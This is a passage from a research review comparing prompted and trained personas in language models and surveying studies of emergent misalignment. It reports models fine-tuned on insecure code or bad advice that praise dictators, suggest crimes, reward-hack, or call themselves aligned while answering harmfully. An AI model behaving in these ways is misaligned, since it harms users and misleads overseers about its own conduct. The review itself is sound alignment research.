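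Yang then repeated the nudging experiment with Llama-3-70B as the base model and the tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to supply the nudges. Most of the nudges came early in the answer, and a short opening in the tuned model's style was enough to lower the branching factor quickly. Yang concluded that the base model already contained the narrow paths the tuned model follows. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports the same experiment, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

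Part of the drop in branching factor would have happened without a tuned-style opening. Yang found that both base and tuned models usually become more predictable as they write, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When Yang replaced the start of the text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then began to fall again. A good control is an opening of the same length in another voice, such as the first line of a rude forum post. If the tuned model's opening narrows the continuation much more than the control does, the extra narrowing probably comes from the Assistant persona.

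Nudging also reduces variety by design, since the small model supplies the words where the base model is most uncertain. Even if the base model is very predictable after "Thank you for asking!", it may begin its answers in many different ways when it isn't given an opening. A test of mode collapse should give the base model a fixed prompt and let it write the whole answer.

Lake and colleagues used the URIAL prompt to try to make the base version of Llama 2 answer like the tuned one. On the advice questions, the average overlap between two answers from the same model was 0.11 for the base model, 0.24 for the base model with the prompt and 0.34 for the tuned model, so the prompt reproduced a little over half of the increase from tuning. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.17, 0.23 and 0.36, so it reproduced about a third. Length may explain part of the remaining gap, because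 the tuned model's answers were about twice as long as the prompted ones.

Lake and colleagues also argue that tuning loses less variety than it seems to. On controversial questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the tuned model tended to present both sides in one long answer. Repeated answers from the tuned model resemble each other partly because each covers several views. Prompting the base model for a balanced answer could plausibly make its answers similar in the same way.

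However, presenting both sides can't explain why a model prefers one number when asked for a random one. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama-3.1 and four tuned versions of it for a random integer from 0 to 10, 1,500 times each. The base model's answers were much closer to uniform, while Meta's own tuned version answered 7 most of the time. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the base model repeated itself about as often as expected by chance. All the tuned versions avoided repeats, and their sequences most often had none.

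The same predictability hurt the tuned models at rock-paper-scissors. West and Potts had base and tuned models play against a program that had access to the probability of each of their moves. The 70-billion-parameter base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate, and the gap was 50 points for Meta's tuned version. In a small study, human judges found the base model's poems the most original, and tuning seemed to make poems more pleasant but less original.

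As with the favourite numbers that janus found, a persona could explain these results, since people also like 7 and avoid repeats. But 7 was already the base model's most common answer, so tuning may have made the most probable answer more probable, whatever the persona. West and Potts did not try to prompt the base model into the tuned model's habits, but their task would suit such a test well. An experimenter could write a prompt that describes the Assistant persona without mentioning numbers, check that the base model then reproduces the tuned model's advice and refusals, and ask it for a random integer. If tuning selects a persona, the base model should now answer 7 most of the time. If its answers stay nearly uniform, the preference for 7 probably isn't part of the prompted persona.

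### When the prompt fails

A base model can fail to imitate a tuned one for several reasons, and the simplest is an unsuitable prompt format. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well 120 base models and their tuned versions predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games such as bargaining and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each prompt ended in an unfinished line of structured data, which the model had to complete with a decision such as "accept" or "reject". When the researchers replaced this line with an unstructured ending, the probability that base models gave to valid decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%. A researcher could easily mistake this drop for an inability to predict people's choices.

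In a suitable format, the base models predicted people's decisions better than the tuned ones. Shapira and colleagues left out pairs in which either model rarely gave a valid decision or neither predicted people well. In 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons, the base model's predictions correlated more closely with what people did. The base models still won about five times as often as they lost when both models received the same format, whether plain text or the tuned model's chat template. In further tests on bargaining and negotiation, the researchers varied the instructions, for instance by asking the models to predict what a human would do or by assigning them a selfish or emotional persona. The base models won 959 of these 1,003 comparisons.

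So neither the format nor these simple instructions removed the difference. The experiment did not include a search for a prompt that would make a base model predict the way its tuned version does, so such a prompt may exist.

Results from bargaining games are some evidence against the strict form of persona selection. In the first round, the tuned model predicted people's moves better than the base model in 61 of 93 comparisons, but from the second round on, the base model was better in 82 of 86. If tuning had only changed the priors, the two models' predictions should have become more alike as the record of a person's moves grew, but the tuned models fell behind. It is only suggestive, because people may also play closer to the textbook in the first round, and tuned models were better at predicting textbook play. In one-shot games, the tuned models were better in 57 of 71 comparisons.

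A failure may also mean that the experimenter did not search hard enough. To check this, the experimenter can give the base model a secret prompt, train a copy to answer the same way without the prompt, and ask a colleague to imitate the copy by prompting the original. A successful prompt certainly exists in this case, so if the colleague can't find one, their failure to imitate an ordinary tuned model is weak evidence against persona selection.

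Base models can also be bad at following instructions. Lin and colleagues note that they may repeat the question or invent new ones instead of answering. Example dialogues help, as does testing the model on other characters. If it can stay consistent with a detailed description of a ship's captain but not with one of the Assistant persona, the failure is less likely to come from a general difficulty following instructions.

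If the imitation still fails after these checks, tuning may have taught the model a skill. Lin and colleagues accept that tuning may still be needed for coding, mathematics and systems that act in an environment. Fei and colleagues note that developers now often train for such skills directly. The successes with Llama 2 and Mistral are therefore only limited evidence about current models, which receive much more of this training.

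### What success shows

A successful prompt shows that the base model could already produce the behaviour, but not that tuning produced it in the same way. Tuning may still have given every character the same habit, as with the scarecrow joke.

Recent base models complicate this test because the internet now contains many conversations with ChatGPT and similar assistants, and some developers add example dialogues to the later stages of pretraining. A base model trained on this material may imitate an AI assistant very well because it has learned from the output of earlier tuned models. Prompting would then bring out a persona that was in the base model only because somebody else's tuning had helped create it. A base model whose training text predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is better for testing whether ordinary human writing is enough to produce the persona.

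Prompt length also matters, because a long enough prompt can teach a base model almost anything, including a list of the right answers. Tuning may bring out something the base model could already do, which is *elicitation*, or add something new, which is *teaching*. To tell them apart, one can compare the number of bits in the prompt with the number of bits by which it reduces the base model's divergence from the tuned model, summed over all the answers in the test. The number of bits in the prompt is −log₂ of its probability under the base model.

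Suppose the 1,011 tokens of URIAL take 3 bits each to encode, or about 3,000 bits in total, and lower the divergence from 60 nats per answer to 15. The prompt then saves 45 nats, or about 65 bits, on each answer. After 47 answers the total saving exceeds the length of the prompt, and after a thousand it reaches 65,000 bits. Such a large saving from a short prompt would suggest elicitation. Lin and colleagues' results also suggest it, though they measured only quality. With a single example and a prompt of 543 tokens, Llama-2-70B scored 4.62, nearly as high as its tuned version at 4.67.

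Suppose tuning taught the model 200 invented product codes of 20 bits each. A prompt that lists them takes at least 4,000 bits and saves about 4,000 bits if the test includes each code once. It doesn't help with any code that isn't on the list. Such a prompt teaches the base model the codes, since no choice of character would have supplied them.

In many cases, tuning teaches a model something new and also draws on abilities it already has. For example, a base model may need a one-page manual before it can use a new software tool, and then use it correctly in thousands of different tasks. The model learned the commands from the manual but already had the ability to apply them. Counting bits gives the proportion that was new, which is more informative than asking whether tuning taught the model anything.

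The same method works for tuning. Before training on each example, the experimenter records how many bits the model needs to predict the reply. If tuning mostly elicits existing behavior, the number of bits should fall sharply after a few examples, even for replies on unrelated topics. If it mostly teaches new behavior, the number should fall slowly and only for replies that resemble those the model has already seen.

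## Comparing a prompted persona with a trained one

Even when a prompt reproduces a tuned model's answers, training may have produced them in a different way. A more direct test is to give the same model the same persona in several ways. An experimenter can describe Charles Darwin in a prompt, fill the prompt with first-person facts about his life, or train the model to answer as him. After checking that the versions act equally like Darwin, the experimenter looks for differences in the persona's depth, such as whether the model still defends Darwin's mistaken beliefs when questioned.

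Persona selection predicts no such differences, because a prompt and training would both change only Darwin's weight, not his replies. If both methods give him a weight of 0.95 on a new question, the two versions should answer it alike. If training changes the model's dispositions, the trained version could answer differently even at the same weight.

A difference between the prompted and trained models would not be conclusive, because "Darwin" may refer to more than one persona. A model told to be Darwin may imitate a modern actor who knows about DNA and avoids mentioning it, while training may select a Darwin who has never heard of it. Most experiments so far have started with models already tuned as assistants, so they are only indirect evidence about how a base model becomes an assistant.

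### Matching on identity isn't enough

Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *Personascope* (2026), gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, using either a two-sentence system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation), 32 biographical examples in context, or one of two kinds of training. Every version introduced itself as Voldemort, but their answers differed when they were asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. The version with examples in context refused to help, the prompted version recommended turning the public against the journalists, and one trained version suggested finding something compromising in the journalists' past.

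The system prompt did at least as well as ordinary training on every measure of identity, such as staying in character when asked to step out of it. Training produced more harmful behaviour on a few other measures. One commenter doubted the result, citing research in which training held up much better than prompting against adversarial questions. Wording also affected the score on one test of whether Voldemort makes excuses in character, which fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when Berczi and colleagues replaced a leading question with an open one.

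### Does the model represent Darwin's beliefs as true?

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for differences inside the model as well as in its answers. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and their 15 personas included Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they generated two sets of 120 false statements on similar topics. The person would have believed the statements in the first set, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and rejected those in the second.

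They measured belief with a *truth probe*, a classifier that reads from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. If a is the vector of activations at the end of a statement, the probe computes a score s = w · a + b. Training on 800 true and 800 false statements sets w and b so that true statements score higher. To compare models, they rescaled the scores:

calibrated score = (s − s_F) / (s_T − s_F)

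where s_F and s_T are the average scores of false and true statements. A typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1, so a shift of +0.05 covers a twentieth of the distance between them.

They also adapted two behavioural tests from *Believe It or Not* (2025), which compared ways of implanting false facts in a model. In the challenge test, the experimenter writes a false claim into the model's previous turn and then replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second model judges whether the first defends the claim. In the generalization test, the experimenter asks another question whose answer depends on the claim.

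Sturgeon and colleagues induced the personas by system prompt, by up to 32 biographical exchanges in context, and by training on 300 answers in character. They also used *Open Character Training*, a more elaborate method. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character over its usual ones, and then trains it on self-descriptions in the character's voice. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment from training on bad medical advice. The results for Llama were:

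| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice (emergent misalignment) | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on 300 answers identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time, but when challenged it usually gave up the character's false beliefs, often while staying in character. For Darwin, backing down may be true to the character, since the prompt describes him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty. But modesty can't explain the whole result, because across the 15 personas the model defended 64.9% of the true claims the person would have accepted.

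This training and the system prompt both lowered the probe's scores for false statements in general, but lowered them less for the persona's own beliefs. The difference was 0.86 with the prompt and 0.93 after training, on the probe's original scale. Persona selection predicts this similarity, but the trained model also had the persona's system prompt during the test, so it might have resembled the prompted model whatever the training had done.

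With 32 examples in context, the difference was only about half as large, at 0.46. But the model also took on the persona's identity only 50.4% of the time, so the smaller difference doesn't necessarily mean that examples work differently.

Open Character Training had a larger effect, even though its models had the same system prompts. After this training, a probe retrained for the new model gave lower scores to modern truths that the persona's era rejected, and the model denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before. The prompt, the examples in context and the 300 answers didn't significantly lower the probe's scores for those truths. An actor playing Darwin keeps his modern knowledge, so the lower scores are evidence that Open Character Training produced something other than the prompted role.

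The probe results for Open Character Training and emergent misalignment are closer than they appear in the table. The +0.124 for Open Character Training is the shift in the persona's beliefs relative to the matched falsehoods at layer 30, where a probe trained on plain text did not separate true from false statements in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe worked and where Sturgeon and colleagues measured emergent misalignment, the shift was +0.201.

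The misalignment figures also concern different statements. The +0.28 is for denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the 56% covers 13 categories, some of them about harmless facts such as the capital of Germany. The model defended falsehoods at high rates in all 13, so the training seems to have made it less willing to retract claims in general. However, it defended only 35% of ordinary truths, so it was not simply refusing to back down.

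Persona selection could explain some of this. The misaligned model gave harmful answers to only 6% of open-ended questions, but the challenge test begins with a false claim in the model's own turn, which is evidence that a bad character is speaking. If that evidence multiplied the odds of the bad character by 20, the character's weight would rise from 6% to 56%. Persona selection wouldn't explain the probe result as easily, because the statements there appeared in the user's turn.

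Sturgeon and colleagues also trained Llama as the mathematician Ada Lovelace, using the same settings and the same number of examples (7,049) as when they trained the misaligned model on bad medical advice. The Lovelace model defended 3.3% of her false beliefs, while the misaligned model defended 45.8% of false claims. The amount of data therefore doesn't explain the difference. But both models were trained, and the experiment had no prompted version of the misaligned character.

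They suggest that ordinary persona training directs the model to a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes its worldview. As evidence, they report the cosine between the probe's truth direction before and after training, where 1 means no change and 0 means the two directions are unrelated. The cosine was 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.97 for persona training, but the 0.97 was measured at layer 30. At layer 56, the cosine was 0.82 for persona training and 0.40 for Open Character Training. If a rotated truth direction indicates a changed worldview, Open Character Training changed the model's worldview more than emergent misalignment did.

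Truth probes may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds, and many old scientific beliefs sound plausible. When Sturgeon and colleagues filled Llama's prompt with neutral facts about subjects such as Antarctica, the probe still scored the persona's beliefs above the matched falsehoods by 0.33 at layer 30. The gap was 0.88 with biographical facts about the persona and 0.67 with facts about other historical figures, so much of the effect was not specific to the persona. But the probe seems to measure something related to behaviour. After persona training, the model defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above.

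### Broad effects from examples in context

If narrow training has broad effects because it selects a persona, narrow examples in a prompt should have broad effects too. Afonin and colleagues reported in 2026 that narrow examples in a prompt can make a model broadly misaligned. Kim, Berczi and Ududec note that earlier demonstrations in context relied on examples of the undesirable behaviour itself.

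Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used harmless examples instead. They filled the prompt with biographical facts that fit Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace and favourite music, without naming him. After about ten facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler, and its alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell from about 91 to 74.

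Kim and colleagues extended the experiment to nine personas and thirteen models. The models adopted the persona at least half the time after 3 to 10 facts. Harmless personas caused almost no misalignment, but models that adopted harmful ones gave those personas' characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. Broad effects therefore don't prove that training changed a model's dispositions, since a prompt can produce them without changing any parameters.

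Adoption rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, in an S-shaped curve called a *sigmoid*. Bigelow and colleagues derive the curve from belief updating. If p is the persona's probability after N examples, its log-odds are

log [p / (1 − p)] = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the prior log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes later examples count for less. For instance, let b = −6, γ = 2 and α = 0.5. One example gives the persona a probability of 2%, four give 12%, nine give 50%, sixteen give 88% and twenty-five give 98%. The evidence builds up gradually, but most of the visible change happens between the fourth and sixteenth examples.

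Berczi and colleagues propose that training adds another term to these log-odds. If training adds 4, the midpoint moves from nine examples to one, while γ and α stay the same. Such a shift would match strict persona selection, but they had not yet fitted such curves for training and context together.

They tested whether examples of an ordinary AI assistant's answers could undo the training. After two passes through the Hitler facts, GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the assistant's answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, the figures were 99% and 14%. A stronger prior on the Hitler persona could be enough to explain the later model's resistance, even though that model seems much more deeply changed. If the loss of alignment is proportional to the persona's weight, the assistant's answers reduced that weight from 71% to 23% in the earlier model, a drop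 of 2.1 in log-odds. The same drop from 99% leaves 92% and recovers only 7% of the loss, less than the 14% they observed.

Another detail fits the simple formula less well. In the models from the first two passes, four or eight answers from the assistant made the Hitler persona more likely, and further answers then made it less likely. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format brought out the persona because it resembled the training data. If so, training had changed how much this format raises the probability of the Hitler persona, which is inconsistent with strict persona selection.

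Examples in context also failed to produce broad effects in some cases where training does. Training on archaic bird names can make a model answer like someone from the 1800s, but up to 90 such examples in a prompt produced essentially no change. Lists of German cities and Israeli dishes also failed. Berczi and colleagues suggest that these facts don't point clearly enough to a familiar character. If so, many more examples might work. If each example in the calculation above were a tenth as informative, the midpoint would move from 9 examples to 900, and an experiment that stopped at 90 would find almost no effect.

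The two routes also differed in *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, which trained Qwen3-32B on documents describing Qwen3 as believing something false. Afterwards, the model acted as though it held the belief when the system prompt called it Qwen3, but not otherwise. When the information was in context instead, the model acted as though Qwen3 held the belief, but did not act on the belief itself. In a reply to a comment, Berczi and colleagues describe a similar contrast in their early experiments, where personas from context were usually role-play and trained ones were "realized" to a larger degree, though they say they can't tell exactly where role-play ends and realization begins.

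### An evil prompt and training on insecure code

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared how harmful answers varied across prompts in trained and prompted models. They trained four models on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, and tested them on 2,000 prompts from ordinary users. For each prompt, they measured how far the model's activations before training were from the average for the training prompts. They checked whether answers to the more distant prompts were less evil after training, as rated by another model from 0 to 100. For comparison, they told the original models to be evil or showed them eight evil answers in context.

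| Route | Correlation between distance and evil | Average evil score |
|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code | −0.745 | 27.68 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.082 | 49.94 |
| Eight evil answers in context | +0.429 | 17.46 |

After training, evil answers came mostly in response to prompts that resembled the training data. Neither kind of prompting produced this pattern on average, and Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona. They acknowledge earlier work in which internal directions found with an evil prompt also tracked the effects of training. Prompting and training may therefore share some internal mechanisms and still differ in which prompts lead to harmful answers.

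The correlation for the evil prompt averages near zero, but it differs greatly between models. It was −0.663 for Olmo, slightly stronger than after training (−0.645), and +0.693 for Gemma.

The average evil scores also show that the methods differed in strength. A strong prompt might push so many answers towards the top of the scale that the judge could no longer rank them reliably, which would weaken the correlation. Strength is a less convincing explanation for the result with in-context examples, which had a weaker effect than training and a correlation in the opposite direction.

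That reversal may be due to the choice of examples. The eight evil answers were to open-ended questions about subjects such as ruling the world, but Li and colleagues measured each prompt's distance from the insecure code. A prompt far from the code may be close to those questions. If evil behavior spreads most to prompts that resemble the examples, prompting and training could follow the same rule and still give correlations with opposite signs. An experimenter could check this by putting insecure code in the context, or by measuring distance from the eight questions.

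### Matching the dose

A fair comparison requires testing both prompting and training at several strengths. The experimenter might prompt the model with 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 examples, and save copies of the model at several points during training. They then pair prompted models with trained copies that show the behaviour at the same rate on one set of questions, and compare the two members of each pair on a different set. Pairs with rates near the middle of the range are the most informative, because near 0% or 100% even large differences in log-odds barely change the rate.

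One way to compare a prompted persona with a trained one is to add prompted models to the plot where Mukherjee and colleagues found a single line relating unsafe advice in the training domain to unsafe advice elsewhere. If the prompted models fall on the line, prompting and training differ only in strength on this measure. If they fall well away from it at every dose, the two methods differ in kind. Training different layers can also change the slope, so the prompted models should be compared with lines from models trained on different layers.

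The comparison also depends on which model wrote the training examples. In the experiment with historical personas, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 300 answers for each character, so Llama learned another model's version of Darwin. A better control would be to train Llama on the answers it gives when prompted to be Darwin, then remove the prompt. If the trained model defended the aether more firmly than the prompted one at the same dose, a different portrayal of Darwin in the training data could not explain the gap.

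## How far narrow training spreads to unrelated traits

Training a model to answer as Darwin gives it examples of a whole character. Researchers can instead train a model on a single habit, such as writing insecure code, and then ask it unrelated questions. If its answers change too, the pattern of changes is a clue to what the training did.

Persona selection predicts which traits should change. If training on data D only changes how probable each persona is, then persona z ends up with a weight proportional to p(z) · p(D | z), and the probability of some other trait T becomes

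p(T | D) = Σ_z p(z | D) · p(T | z)

Narrow training makes an unrelated trait more common if the personas who would have produced the training data also tend to have that trait. For example, if people who give reckless medical advice in human writing are often reckless with money, training on bad medical advice should also make the model's financial advice worse.

If tuning changes a model's dispositions, the trained habit could stay narrow, spread to tasks with similar wording, or affect unrelated behaviour that depends on the same parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) calls spread through shared parameters *accumulation* and contrasts it with *inference*, in which training changes the model's estimate of who wrote the text.

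Persona selection and changed dispositions are hard to tell apart because the network learned its parameters from human writing, so traits that go together in people may share parameters. Finding that a change spreads is therefore only weak evidence for either one. The experiments are useful mainly for showing which traits change and what happens in the controls.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions the team had registered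 in advance.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the user asked for it as material for a security course. The second control matters more for persona selection because the outputs barely differ and only the writer's apparent intent changes.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the comparison between insecure and secure code on GPT-4o and 12 open models. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code reduced alignment in all four models it tested, but these were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at telling a saboteur from a careless programmer. This would fit persona selection, but confirming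 it would require measuring that ability in the base models.

In the open models that became misaligned, the misalignment appeared late. On average, these models had learned 93% of the insecure coding task by the last checkpoint where their alignment was indistinguishable from the secure-code control's. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task.

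Persona selection can explain this delay between insecure code and broader misalignment. Even if one malicious persona produces both, a change in its prior alone can make the code appear first. Suppose, for illustration, that before training the malicious persona has odds of 1 to 1,000 after a coding request and 1 to 1,000,000 after an everyday question. If training multiplies both by 10,000, the malicious persona has a 91% chance of answering the coding request and a 1% chance of answering the everyday question. Another factor of 100 raises these to 99.9% and 50%. If only the prior changes, the gap between the two log-odds should stay constant throughout training, which researchers could check with saved checkpoints.

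The security-course control doesn't always work. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each version of the data, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. Nadaf also calculated how much the first training step favoured misaligned answers over aligned ones. On this more sensitive measure, insecure code favoured misaligned answers more than the educational version did on 69% of the groups of prompts, as expected. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect that the two versions shared, and a first step on harmless chat favoured misaligned answers more strongly than one on insecure code did. In this model, at least, most of the first step's effect had little to do with the writer's intent.

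### Bird names, bad advice and bad taste

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, claiming for example that the United States has 38 states. The change affected facts as well as vocabulary, so the model had learned more than an old-fashioned style. Nothing in the data was harmful, so the tuning could not have weakened the model's safety training either.

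Persona selection explains the result well, because people who used those names mostly lived in the 19th century. However, training may have changed the model's predictions about the date but not about the speaker. One could distinguish these explanations by asking the trained model to write a dialogue between two people with different views and checking whether both live in the 19th century.

Training on bad advice causes broad misalignment more readily than training on insecure code. Turner and colleagues (2025) built separate datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Training on them produced broad misalignment even in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly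 harmful advice about medicine, law or security. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after training on good advice in the same fields.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports the same contrast for GPT-4o in many domains. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. The effect also appeared when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward its o3-mini reasoning model for wrong answers. In its written reasoning, the trained model occasionally described its role as a "bad boy persona". OpenAI recommends predicting such effects by asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on".

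That question is harder to answer for a dataset that Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as naming out-of-tune recorder solos as its favourite music. The model became broadly misaligned, while training on popular tastes had no such effect. One possible explanation is that someone who claims to love out-of-tune recorder solos is probably being sarcastic or trying to provoke. But this explanation is easy to think of after seeing the result, and few people would have used it to predict the result.

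The misalignment can also be easy to reverse. OpenAI took a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code, and 120 examples were enough to bring measured misalignment to 0%. So few examples can outweigh thousands because training doesn't treat each one as an equal piece of evidence about the speaker. Once the model predicts insecure code well, further examples of it change the parameters very little. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that misalignment hidden by later training can return in a coding context.

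### Training on the same outputs with an excuse

If training examples are evidence about which persona is speaking, they should be weaker evidence when the prompt gives a good reason for the behavior. Suppose that after an ordinary request, a malicious persona writes insecure code with probability 0.8 and a helpful one with probability 0.001. One insecure answer then multiplies the odds of the malicious persona by 800. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code and both personas provide it with probability 0.9, the same answer does not change the odds.

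Tan and colleagues tested a technique based on this idea, called *inoculation prompting*. During training, they put a system prompt calling for the unwanted trait before each example, and they removed it at test time. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, unpopular tastes or examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Schreiber and Goldstein report that misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to about 3%.

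The prompt has to describe the behaviour. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues found that a prompt saying the model's code often contained a subtle error also worked, but a placebo with very similar wording, saying only that users often asked for code, did not.

Disposition change can explain all of this without mentioning anyone's intentions. When a prompt already makes a reply likely, training has less left to change. Training pushes up the *logit* of the reply's next token, the score from which the network computes that token's probability p, in proportion to 1 − p. A prompt that raises p from 0.01 to 0.9 reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.1. Tan and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, in which the prompt makes the data less surprising and so weakens the pressure to change the model everywhere.

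In a simple experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters, which led it to use both on unrelated questions. When each training example began with the inoculation prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though often still in capitals. Inoculation therefore works even on a trait that needs no excuse and implies nothing about the speaker's character, so its success with insecure code is only modest evidence for persona selection.

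The prompt can also work by naming a character the model has just learned about. Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that Bob answers in Spanish and Alice in capital letters, then trained it on capitalised Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" protected against Spanish about as well as a prompt that named the language. "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals than a direct instruction, and Tan and colleagues don't know why.

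### Why the habit doesn't stay narrow

A model can learn the narrow habit without becoming broadly misaligned. After Tan and colleagues removed the prompt, the inoculated models still wrote insecure code, but their answers to other questions were mostly harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein found much the same pattern in their early checkpoints. So learning the task doesn't by itself explain why ordinary training so often produces broad misalignment.

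Persona selection offers one explanation for why narrow training spreads. Human writing contains few people who sabotage code but are otherwise decent, so a persona like that starts with a low prior. The alternative is that training finds or keeps the general solution more easily, whatever characters the model knows. Turner and colleagues suggested that the general solution may be more stable. A narrow solution has to change the model's behaviour on some prompts and preserve it on all the others, which may take a larger change to the parameters.

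The Spanish experiment shows that a habit can spread from maths to every other topic without help from any stereotype about mathematicians, but this is still the same trait on new topics. When training on insecure code leads a model to praise dictators, a different trait changes, and only changes of this kind test whether traits move together as they do in people. Mukherjee and colleagues' line relating unsafe medical advice to unsafe do-it-yourself advice mostly measures the spread of a single trait.

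Narrow training may spread partly because a general habit is easier for a model to learn than one limited to a single topic. Researchers could test how much this explains by training a model on habits that aren't typical of any kind of person, such as ending every answer about chemistry with a semicolon. If such habits spread to other topics as easily as bad advice does, that part of the effect can be explained without a persona.

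Nadaf varied the number of topics instead. Splitting a fixed amount of bad training data across four domains caused more broad misalignment than expected from combining the parameter changes of separately trained models, even after allowing for the greater variety of the data. Persona selection predicts this because a persona who gives bad medical advice may merely be ignorant about medicine, but there are fewer innocent explanations for bad advice in four unrelated fields.

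### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

If narrow training selects a malicious persona, the model should describe itself as that persona would. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets, then showed each model descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked which it resembled more. They also collected ten answers to each of 350 sensitive questions and recorded how often at least one of the ten was harmful.

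| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Worst of ten answers harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical and extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Llama 3.1 70B split the same way, though less sharply. Weckauff and colleagues conclude that narrow training does not produce one consistent malicious persona.

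In the second test, each model had to pick its own answer from a pair. After training on insecure code, the model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful. But every pair contained one harmless and one harmful answer, so a model that always picked the harmless one would get nearly the same results without recognising its own answers. The second test therefore nearly repeats the first.

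A defender of persona selection could say that the three models that denied being misaligned had taken on a deceitful persona. An assistant that hides flaws in its code would naturally also claim to be trustworthy. That explains the insecure-code model, but not why a model trained on bad legal advice would lie about itself when one trained on bad medical advice admits to being misaligned. Persona selection can accommodate both results by assuming two malicious personas, one candid and one deceitful, but then it doesn't predict which one a given model will adopt.

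The origin of the datasets may matter more than their topics. The three datasets that produced a confession all came from Turner and colleagues, and the other three came from other researchers. The legal and security examples come from a collection that Chua and colleagues filtered to remove anything overtly harmful. That collection also contains medical advice. If a model trained on that advice called itself aligned, the way the examples were written would be a better explanation than their subject. Weckauff and colleagues compared their trained models only with the original model, so training on good advice in the same six fields would be a useful control.

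### Villains in human writing and traits in unrelated data

Persona selection suggests that training on real human writing about villains should produce misalignment too. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated internal features linked to misalignment. They had another model clean up the documents while preserving their content and tone, paired each with a suitable question, and trained three models on the results. The most misaligned version gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time, and about a third of its answers were incoherent.

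GPT-4o-mini then wrote new questions and answers, using the same documents only as inspiration. After training on these, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. Training on similar questions and answers inspired by random documents led to 4.0% misaligned answers. Both the content and the form of the data therefore contributed to the misalignment.

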